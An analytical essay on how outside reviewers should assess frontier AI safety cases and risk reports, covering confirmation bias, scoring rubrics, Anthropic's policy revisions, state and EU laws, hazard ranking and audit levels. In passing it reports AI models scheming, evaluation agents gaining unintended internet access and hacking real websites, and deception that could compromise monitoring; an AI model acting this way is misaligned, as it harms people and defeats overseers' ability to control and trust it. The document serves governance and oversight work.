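Habli and colleagues call the evidence weak, which is notable because they work at the University of York, where much of the modern method originated. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) also point out that engineers have many methods for assessing confidence in a safety case, but little is known about which ones they use.

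The main alternative is to make companies follow detailed technical standards, and the evidence that this works is no better. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards are responsible. Habli and colleagues therefore sketch a study comparing safety cases with the alternatives. Some developers of aircraft software would write a safety case, others would keep a detailed hazard log, and others would follow the usual standard. The researchers would then count software-related safety events over five years.

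They hypothesize that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference to a conventional braking system, because engineers already understand brakes, but would reduce safety events in an aircraft that taxis by itself. If they are right, careful argument should be especially useful for AI, where there are few established designs to copy. But they doubt that managers would pay for the same assurance work twice, and it is unclear whether industry would fund the study.

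### The danger of arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases can do harm because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and ignore evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among her main objections, along with arguing for safety after the fact. Haddon-Cave found both problems in his review of the Nimrod. Leveson would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

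If she is right, depth reviewers have a problem too, because they may receive good evidence and sound reasoning from a company that never looked where it might have found something worrying.

Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, though they reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* replies that a good case also has to examine why the system may be unsafe. That fairly describes good practice, but Leveson's objection is about how people behave when their job is to argue for safety, and telling them to be open-minded may not change their behavior much.

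In a countercase, people argue against the safety case, as outside reviewers did in three countercases to Google DeepMind's argument. They will be biased towards finding fault, so someone still has to weigh the two cases fairly. The cruise control ratings suggest that experts may not agree about which objections are any good.

Haddon-Cave wanted to change the question by calling the document a "risk case". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They also object to AI companies writing a risk case alongside a safety case, because proponents of the risk case meant it to replace the safety case.

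Independent review is the most familiar remedy, but the independent adviser on the Nimrod signed off the work without reading the manufacturer's reports. Reviewers also need enough time. A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). With that much to read, reviewers may check the presentation and neglect the argument.

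AI reviewers might help here because they don't get bored. Yu and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that they could detect some flaws but also made things up and gave comments too generic to be useful. Those models are far behind the current ones, which might do much better.

No experiment seems to have shown that any of these remedies reduces bias in safety cases. A countercase responds most directly to Leveson, since it requires somebody to look for the evidence that the original writers had reason to miss.

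### The dispute among AI researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shares Leveson's worry. He expects that writing a safety case would make researchers think worse, because they would have to argue that their model is safe. But Joshua Clymer, who helped bring safety cases to AI, expects most of their value to come from making researchers think more clearly.

Clymer's example is a failure too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Suppose a model turns hostile in one conversation out of 100,000. Ten thousand test conversations would miss this about 90% of the time, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 1,000 hostile ones. A developer who had to explain why the test results should hold in real use would be more likely to notice this problem than one who only ran the tests.

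Greenblatt also doubts that companies could make convincing safety cases for very capable models within about four years. They would need much better protection against theft and against scheming by the models, and he doesn't expect a company to slow down on its own if it can't make the case. He would therefore prefer researchers to look for evidence of danger that outsiders can understand. He is wary of tests that would support a safety case if they went well but would change nobody's plans if they went badly. His colleague Buck Shlegeris also thinks safety researchers spend too much time on scenarios in which companies would accept very burdensome precautions.

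Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the way AI researchers have been using the method. This answers only part of his criticism. He also predicts how people at AI companies will behave when a release depends on the argument, and a better definition of a safety case doesn't make that prediction wrong.

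Greenblatt and Clymer still both prefer risk reports for now, Clymer because they take less work and can win political support more easily. They disagree mainly about how arguing for safety affects the person doing it. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same model with the same hidden faults, asking half to argue that it is safe and half to report its risks, and counting how many faults each team disclosed.

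### Why simple formulas often beat experts

The strongest evidence for counting comes from psychology, where researchers have compared predictions by experts and by formulas with actual outcomes. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons, including predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

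*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared predictions by experts and formulas in health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The formulas kept their advantage whether or not the experts were experienced.

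The formula doesn't even need the right weights, as Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Equal weighting means putting every measure on the same scale, with higher always meaning better, and adding them up. Suppose a university's applicants average 600 on a test, with a standard deviation of 100, and 3.0 in grades, with a standard deviation of 0.4. An applicant with 700 and 2.8 is one standard deviation above average on the test and half a standard deviation below on grades, for a total of 0.5. An applicant with 620 and 3.6 scores 0.2 and 1.5, for a total of 1.7, and ranks higher.

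In one data set Dawes used, judges predicted the grades of graduate students in psychology. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.60 for the equally weighted total. A formula built to imitate the judges reached 0.50 because it applied their rules every time, which the judges themselves did not.

A little algebra shows why the weights matter so little. If two measures have correlations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the outcome, and $\rho$ with each other, their equally weighted total has a correlation with the outcome of

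$$\frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}}.$$

With $r_1 = 0.4$, $r_2 = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.3$, this comes to 0.37. The best weights would give 0.41, so ignoring the fact that one measure is twice as informative as the other lowers the result by only 0.04.

Irrelevant measures do much more damage. If someone adds ten items that have nothing to do with the outcome or with any other item, and gives them the same weight, the correlation falls to

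$$\frac{0.4 + 0.2}{\sqrt{2.6 + 10}} \approx 0.17.$$

Equal weighting therefore works well when somebody has already chosen good items. Dawes thought experts were good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. His argument supports combining information by a fixed rule, and that information can include expert judgements. It gives little support to a rubric that only checks whether a document mentions something.

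Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man is very likely to go to the cinema this week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no item for broken legs because they are so rare. Similarly, the lowest available answer in Anthropic's staff survey was "under 50%". That fact could outweigh everything else in that part of the risk report, but nobody would have put it on a checklist beforehand.

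### Checklists and overall ratings

A formula always gives the same result from the same inputs, but people have to supply many of those inputs. Medical educators have compared checklists, which record whether a trainee did each step of a procedure, with global ratings, which score how well the trainee performed on a few broad scales. The trainees practised on mannequins and other simulators.

*A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment* (Ilgen et al., 2015) combined 45 studies. Average agreement between raters was nearly the same for checklists (0.81) and global ratings (0.78). Scores from the two methods correlated at 0.76, so trainees who did well on one tended to do well on the other.

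Global ratings were more consistent across tasks than checklists were, at 0.80 compared with 0.69. They also worked for many procedures, whereas each procedure needed its own checklist. Ilgen and colleagues suggested that global ratings might capture subtler parts of expertise, such as whether someone performs the right steps clumsily.

These results make it hard to argue that counting is always more reliable or that overall judgement is hopeless, but they probably overstate how well AI safety reviewers would do. Medical raters watch a procedure they can do themselves, and it is often obvious who is a beginner. Reviewers of a safety case have only an account of what the developer did, and no model answer to compare it with.

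### Would a tally work for AI safety documents?

A tally is most likely to beat expert judgement when its items are known to relate to the outcome, there are many past cases to check them against, and new cases resemble the old ones. A bank predicting which borrowers will repay their loans can usually meet these conditions fairly well.

Nobody has measured how each item in an AI safety document relates to risk, though it is reasonable to expect that internal audits and clear thresholds reduce it. Even the direction of the relationship can be uncertain, because a company with unusually dangerous models has more reason to describe dangerous capabilities and elaborate safeguards. A detailed document could therefore indicate good precautions, a more hazardous model, or both.

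They also fail the second, because SaferAI had 65 criteria and only twelve frameworks, far too few to work out from the data which criteria matter. Equal weighting avoids having to estimate the weights, which helps when data are scarce, but somebody still has to know which items belong on the list. Because developers keep changing their models and safeguards, a list that worked for last year's documents might not work for next year's.

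Expert judgment isn't always better than a simple tally. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop trustworthy intuitions only where there are regular patterns to learn and good feedback on their judgments. A chess player soon finds out about a bad move, but someone who has reviewed ten AI safety cases has had no catastrophes to learn from and may never find out which of the ten were wrong.

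Depth reviewers can, however, support their intuition with specific criticisms that others can check. Once METR had pointed out the flaw in Anthropic's survey, anyone could see it. Such a criticism can be right even if the next reviewer would have missed it. An overall verdict that the risk is "very low" is much harder to check, and the poor agreement among experts is a good reason to trust it less.

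A simple tally is more likely to work for outcomes that happen often, such as safeguards failing or agents cheating. Researchers could use data from some of the companies to choose five or six items that predict those outcomes, add them up with equal weights, and test whether the total predicts outcomes at the other companies better than experts do. If it did, that would be a good reason to use the tally for those outcomes, but not for a catastrophe that none of the companies had experienced.

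## How do companies respond to being scored or to having to argue?

If a tally predicts well on documents written before anyone had seen the list, it may stop doing so once companies can consult the list as they write. Arguments have a similar problem, because a company that must convince a reviewer has a reason to collect evidence that helps its case. Stelling and colleagues want companies to respond to their scores, and cite research suggesting that companies often react to public ratings, particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

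### Writing to the rubric

SaferAI publishes a suggested improvement next to every score, so a company can see what its framework lacks. The company can then change its practices or only add a paragraph to the framework. Both may raise the score by the same amount, but adding a paragraph usually takes less work.

Suppose a company with the median score of 18% barely mentions the dangers described in the research literature. Under SaferAI's July 2025 weights, covering them was worth 5% of the total. Describing them in substantial detail would raise the company's score on that criterion from 10% to 75%, which adds

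$$0.05 \times (75 - 10) = 3.25$$

points to its total. The company would then have about 21%, level with Meta in fourth place, and a few well-read employees could probably do the writing in a week. Protecting its models properly against theft would cost far more.

Governance commitments may also be easy to write. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow them from other industries, whereas risk analysis for AI may need methods that are not yet fully developed. Setting up an audit team that is willing to contradict the chief executive is expensive and could be one of the most useful things a company does, but the company's framework would read much the same if it had only copied a bank's description of internal audit.

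SaferAI, the assessor, disclosed that it had helped G42 with its framework, which came third of the twelve. G42 did best on governance, where only Anthropic scored higher. SaferAI published the reasons for its scores, and there is no sign that it marked G42 generously. Helping companies improve is also one of the purposes of the criteria. But a company that takes advice from the people who wrote the criteria will probably end up with a framework that fits those criteria well, whether or not its models become any safer. The Future of Life Institute's index uses different criteria and might help distinguish a safer company from one that merely fits SaferAI's criteria, but it doesn't cover G42.

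### Removing promises that a company could break

A coverage count gives companies a reason to state specific thresholds, but xAI left its draft framework's thresholds out of the final version after its Grok 4 model had exceeded some of them. xAI may have decided that they were poor measures of danger. Removing them probably lowered its score, but it also meant that nobody could say its next model had exceeded them.

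Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. If a company gives no reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or is backing out of an inconvenient promise. Someone who scores only the latest version won't notice the change.

Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, and an early entry shows how precise promises lead to small breaches. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and extended the interval to six months. The company reasoned, sensibly, that the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing well.

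In May 2025, the month it first released models with its stricter safeguards against biological weapons, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic said the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. Readers may not find this convincing, but Anthropic gave a reason they can dispute.

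### Anthropic's move from lists to arguments

Until version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* matched levels of capability with "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards required for models at each level. GovAI records that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise and stopped listing required safeguards for future models. For each dangerous capability, the policy now recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, and describes the safeguards such an argument would probably need. Anthropic's own plans are in a separate column and are sometimes much more modest. For example, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel biological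 weapon, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make its safeguards strong enough to withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the rewrite. One is that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The other is that nobody can yet specify which tests and safeguards future models will need, and Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". It admits that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and would prefer independent bodies to decide which arguments are good enough.

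For now, Anthropic mostly judges its own assessments. Its chief executive and risk officer decide whether an assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

Critics objected that people had made important decisions relying on the earlier promises. Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if all of its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. It doesn't promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

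Anthropic could be right that pausing in that situation would do more harm than good, but every other developer can make the same argument. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

The new policy also requires a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one goal that the company met early. In February it set out to build an in-house method of breaking its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The deadline was January 2027, but Anthropic declared success in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of its recent bounties. The goal is specific and useful, but Anthropic chose it, designed the comparison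 and graded the result. A company in that position has a reason to set goals it expects to meet.

### Advocacy in the risk reports

If having to argue turns writers into advocates, Anthropic's risk reports should show some signs of it. After METR criticised the staff survey in the February report, Anthropic planned corrections. These are an improvement because they describe weak evidence more accurately, but they don't strengthen it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which takes the corrections into account, describes a case that still rested primarily on the same survey of 16 people.

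The August 2026 report is more encouraging in some ways. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The report's numbered claims supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. It also disclosed a more capable internal model called Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company's admission that it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

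Anthropic's risk report contains admissions that an advocate would not volunteer. Anthropic disclosed that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that it had let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring. thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, decided after reading this one that they were worth having. Anthropic may find it easier to be candid because it publishes these reports every few months instead of before each release, so an embarrassing admission is less likely to delay a launch. However, this timing also makes the reports less useful for stopping a dangerous launch.

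Other parts look more like advocacy. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. thezvi objects that ruling out eight dangers the company had already prepared for reveals little about one it had not thought of. Anthropic also relies on its monitoring to catch misbehaviour. thezvi replies that the company had failed to notice when models in one of its evaluations gained unintended internet access and hacked real websites. It found out only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

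A company can also change the claim it has to defend. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that a year brings as much progress as two years did before. If AI systems' effective scale used to grow ninefold a year, it would have to grow by a factor of

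$$9 \times 9 = 81.$$

Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown from another cause. Suppose growth would have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since threefold growth takes two years to reach ninefold, but the overall pace is unchanged. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which does not occur in this example.

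That is a fair reading of what the threshold is for, but the definition also affects how much scrutiny the company gets. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public report omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions. Otherwise, outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, and that review can be private or cover only some sections. thezvi now expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would prefer them to honour it anyway. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

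Outside reviewers can more easily find evidence a company has left out if they can see more than its report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. For the November review, METR also received extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

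### Leaving out cyberattacks

The August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but cyberattacks are not one of its core threats. Anthropic's policy addresses the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company says it deals with other risks elsewhere, including in its usage policy. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but still finds the omission odd.

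Anthropic's recommendations to lawmakers make the omission harder to defend. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require frontier developers to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations. A reviewer counting hazards would immediately notice the difference between that list and the August report's, but someone reviewing the report's three main arguments in depth could miss it.

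### What the law rewards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers to cover a list of items. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles ten topics, including capability thresholds, security and the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk, though it doesn't have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days, which should make it harder to weaken a promise without explanation.

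Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. This may favour vague promises, because a company that commits to testing every three months has arguably violated its framework if it finishes three days late, while a commitment to test "as appropriate" is very hard to violate. The fine is small for a company of this size, so its lawyers may worry more about the publicity. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban deters lying, but it doesn't stop a company from making a weak argument that it sincerely believes.

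*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as one that lets companies design their own risk management but gives public bodies the power to check their claims. It treats how detailed frameworks must be as one of the choices California has to make in implementing the law. Requiring more detail would give companies less to gain from being vague.

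Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its Transparency Hub, where it reports on its voluntary commitments, lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures. The separation may also let it set ambitious goals in the policy with less risk of a fine for missing them.

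The European Union's Code of Practice asks companies for both listed items and a justification. A company that signs it must write a framework and assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, it must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is close to listing its own defeaters.

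Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but signing is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public may see only a summary of the justification, so the quality of the arguments will depend heavily on how closely the AI Office reads them.

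New York's RAISE Act is much closer to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer would have had to argue that its model did not. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed this prohibition and replaced much of the text with requirements like those in SB 53. The act therefore mainly requires listed items, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

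## How should a reviewer divide effort between coverage and depth?

A reviewer with a few weeks can't examine everything closely, even when the developer has to supply both a list of risks and an argument, as under the EU's Code of Practice. Whether the reviewer should look at everything briefly or at a few things thoroughly depends on how the risk is spread across the hazards.

### Ten hazards

Suppose a developer's systems have ten hazards that together cause an expected 0.029 catastrophes a year. One hazard contributes 0.020 and the other nine contribute 0.001 each. The developer has the resources either to cut all ten by 30% or to cut one by 90%. The table shows the expected catastrophes a year that remain under each option, both in this case and when all ten hazards are equal.

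| Measures | One hazard dominates | All ten are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Thin measures on all ten | 0.0203 | 0.0203 |
| Strong measures on one | 0.011 if it is the large hazard, 0.0281 if it is a small one | 0.0264 |

Strong measures are by far the best choice if they target the large hazard, but nearly useless if they target a small one. If the hazards are equal, thin measures are better. In general, if the chosen hazard accounts for a share $s$ of the total risk, strong measures remove $0.9s$ of the total and thin measures remove 0.3 of it, so strong measures are better when $s$ is more than a third.

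The developer may not know which hazard is the large one. If it picks correctly with probability $p$, and otherwise picks a small one, strong measures are better on average when

$$0.011p + 0.0281(1 - p) < 0.0203,$$

which means $p$ must be above about 46%. Picking at random gives 10%. Somebody therefore has to find out how the risk is distributed before anyone can choose sensibly.

Nuclear engineers do this with probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is to end in an accident. Guidance from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, covers its use in inspection and maintenance decisions, and its limitations. AI developers don't have comparable failure records, but a rough ranking may be enough. The choice in this example depends only on whether one hazard makes up more than a third of the risk.

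Even a month of excellent work on a small hazard can remove only a small risk, and only if somebody acts on the findings. The sensible order is to look quickly at everything, work out where most of the danger probably lies, and then examine those areas in depth.

### Listing the hazards independently

A reviewer who starts from the developer's list of hazards will tend to miss whatever the developer missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* therefore recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, then compare their analysis with the developer's. The reviewers of DeepMind's case included ways a model could do harm directly and ways it could weaken the company's safeguards so that a later model could do harm. Staff who rely too much on AI could also weaken the safeguards, even without a misaligned model, and a list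 of catastrophic outcomes alone would leave this out.

Reviewers can also find gaps by looking outside AI. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, compared a trial safety case with British guidance on threats from employees. They found that the case did not cover an AI system influencing staff to do harm, or helping an outsider access the company's data.

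The reviewer should list the developer's systems as well as their hazards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is most visible. An auditor might test the main public product and miss an internal model with wider permissions, or check the security of the public service when the stored model is easier for thieves to reach. Either audit could be accurate about what the auditor examined and still give a misleading picture of the company.

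The reviewer can then rank the hazards using three questions from car safety: how severe the harm would be, how often people would be exposed to it, and how easily someone could control the situation. The DeepMind reviewers applied these questions to scheming and judged the severity high and the exposure potentially high, depending on how widely Google used the model, but were unsure about control.

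The ranking could be badly wrong, especially for hazards that have never caused an accident. Reviewers from the same small field may also share the developer's blind spots, so it is worth having several people make their lists separately before discussing them.

### Omissions that should disqualify a safety case

Suppose the developer in the example overlooks the large hazard and takes strong measures against all nine small ones. The remaining risk is

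$$0.020 + 9 \times 0.0001 = 0.0209,$$

slightly more than if it had taken thin measures against all ten. A coverage count would give it nine out of ten.

Some omissions should therefore disqualify a safety case instead of costing it a few points. The reviewer would decline to endorse the conclusion until the developer had dealt with the omission, however good the rest of the document was. For a claim that a system is safe to release, reasonable candidates are:

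- no definition of the harm that the developer claims to have ruled out
- no description of the system as people will use it
- no treatment of a major hazard, and no good reason for leaving it out
- no access to evidence that a load-bearing claim depends on

Brundage and colleagues say that AI auditors, like financial auditors, should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

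An omission disqualifies only the claims it affects. The imaginary developer Birch can still have a sound argument about biological weapons, even though that argument can't justify a release by itself.

If the list of disqualifying omissions is too long, almost every safety case will fail and companies will stop taking the verdict seriously. The reviewer should publish the list beforehand, so that nobody can add an item to fail a particular company or drop one to pass it. Companies may then write their safety cases to cover the listed items, so the reviewer still has to judge whether they have dealt with each problem.

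### Finding the claims that matter most

A reviewer can find the claims that a conclusion depends on by supposing that each main claim is false and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The reviewer should usually start with claims that support several conclusions. Anthropic's staff survey, for example, was important evidence on two separate risks.

The reviewer should also consider how likely each claim is to be wrong. Suppose the developer claims to have eliminated the large hazard and one of the small ones. If the claim about the large hazard has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected risk is $0.1 \times 0.020 = 0.002$. If the claim about the small hazard has a 50% chance of being wrong, the expected risk is only $0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.0005$. The claim about the large hazard deserves more of the reviewer's time even though it is less likely to be wrong, provided that a closer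 look has a realistic chance of exposing an error.

The DeepMind reviewers suggest that reviewers ask the developer which parts of its case it considers weakest, preferably after forming their own view. At least two people should then examine the chosen claims separately, because reviewers of the same safety case often find different faults. They can use a method such as Assurance 2.0 to search for defeaters and weigh the evidence.

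This approach fails if the most important assumption isn't written down. Anthropic's classifiers were a real safeguard, but the report that relied on them left out the fact that some traffic bypassed them. Reviewers may also choose the claims they know how to test instead of the ones that matter.

Checking a random sample of everything else provides some protection and prevents the developer from predicting what will get a close look. Suppose a company has 40 safeguards and four don't work. A reviewer who tests ten at random will miss all four about 30% of the time. If only one is broken, the reviewer will miss it 75% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect widespread carelessness, but it will often miss a single fatal flaw.

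### Reporting hazard by hazard

The reviewer should report a separate result for each hazard, much as medical reviewers now judge each source of bias separately. A report on Birch's model might include these entries:

| Hazard | How closely the reviewers looked | Finding | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Ten days, with the full trial data | The evidence supports the claim for the public chat service | Whether the model helps people obtain restricted materials |
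| Theft of the model | One day, with two staff interviews | No obvious fault | Whether staff follow the procedures they described |
| Cyberattack | Birch supplied no evidence | No conclusion | Whether the model is dangerous at all |

A single total would combine a well-supported finding, a superficial one and a blank. If the review lists them as separate entries, a hospital worried about cyberattack can see that the review doesn't help it. Some readers will still quote only the most favorable entry, so the summary should state the most serious gap.

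Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state what the auditor left out and why, such as because time ran out or access was refused. They also want reports to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. Auditors at the higher levels examine more of the company and rely less on its word.

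| Level | Typical length | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Careless practices and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
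| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable straight away. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought the higher levels might be possible in 2027 with enough investment.

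The levels describe the auditor's confidence rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. Stating the level of confidence is useful because "we found no evidence of danger" means much less after three weeks of testing through a public interface than after a year inside the company.

The scheme is less helpful to a reviewer who lacks the resources for both coverage and depth, because each higher level requires more of both. A single level for a whole audit could also hide that the auditor spent months on biological weapons and an afternoon on model theft. Giving each hazard its own level would solve this.

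The levels draw on auditing in other industries, and nobody appears to have tested whether a level 2 audit of an AI company finds more serious faults than a level 1 audit. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the demand for audits.

### Compliance reviews

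Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep risk acceptable.

One way to check is to turn each commitment into a list of yes-or-no questions. If a company has promised to keep a safety case accurate after release, for example, the reviewer might check whether:

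- two members of staff have the job of monitoring the safety case
- engineers on call have a procedure for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- staff review the possible threats every quarter
- the team meets to discuss the safety case after each release

This is a coverage count, but the reviewer can check the answers against the company's records instead of its public documents. That is a big improvement if the reviewer looks at technical systems as well as policies. A company could still get five yeses with a safety case that was wrong from the start.

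Homewood and colleagues describe compliance reviews that range from minimal to comprehensive. In the most minimal, an accounting firm looks at documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces only that a review took place. The company delays nothing, whatever the reviewer finds. Outsiders would learn almost nothing about risk from this. In the most comprehensive, reviewers also interview staff and examine technical systems every year, and the company delays certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in key areas it named beforehand. Requiring compliance in every area would give the company a stronger incentive to comply, but could also hold up a release over something trivial.

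According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the annual audits start in 2028. An auditor who checks only compliance could correctly report that a company had fully followed a weak framework, so someone else would still need to review the company's arguments.

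### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A good review is wasted if the executive who receives it doesn't understand it. Barrett and colleagues worry that companies are making decisions faster and using AI to produce safety documents, so a coherent document no longer shows that anyone at the company understands the risks.

They propose that the decision-maker write a "Personal Understanding Statement" and defend it. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision, and why it is the right decision to be considering. For each of these, the decision-maker has to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how the case would change in different circumstances, raise plausible objections, and say what revisions would be needed. The decision-maker can rely on experts for some parts but has to justify trusting them.

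The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and says whether the decision depends on it. An executive may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. If the decision depends on an assumption the executive doesn't understand, they should learn enough to understand it, find a good reason to trust someone else's judgment, or not go ahead.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code. They began with DeepMind's scheming case, but it covered only severe harm from use inside Google, whereas the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team first limited the agent to product developers, then changed the decision from deploying it to paying for more safeguards and evidence.

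The exercise clearly improved the plan, and writing the statements showed team members gaps in their understanding. But the method's inventor supported the team, and nobody took the tests of understanding that the team designed, so we don't know whether executives who pass them make better decisions. Even so, asking someone to explain a safety case before signing it takes little effort and would quickly expose anyone who had not read it.

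### Access, independence and time

Any of these methods can fail if the reviewer sees only what the company chooses to show. Deeper access also risks leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by having reviewers work on site or on monitored computers, and by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team. If some evidence must stay secret, the DeepMind reviewers want the developer to say that it exists and explain its role in the argument.

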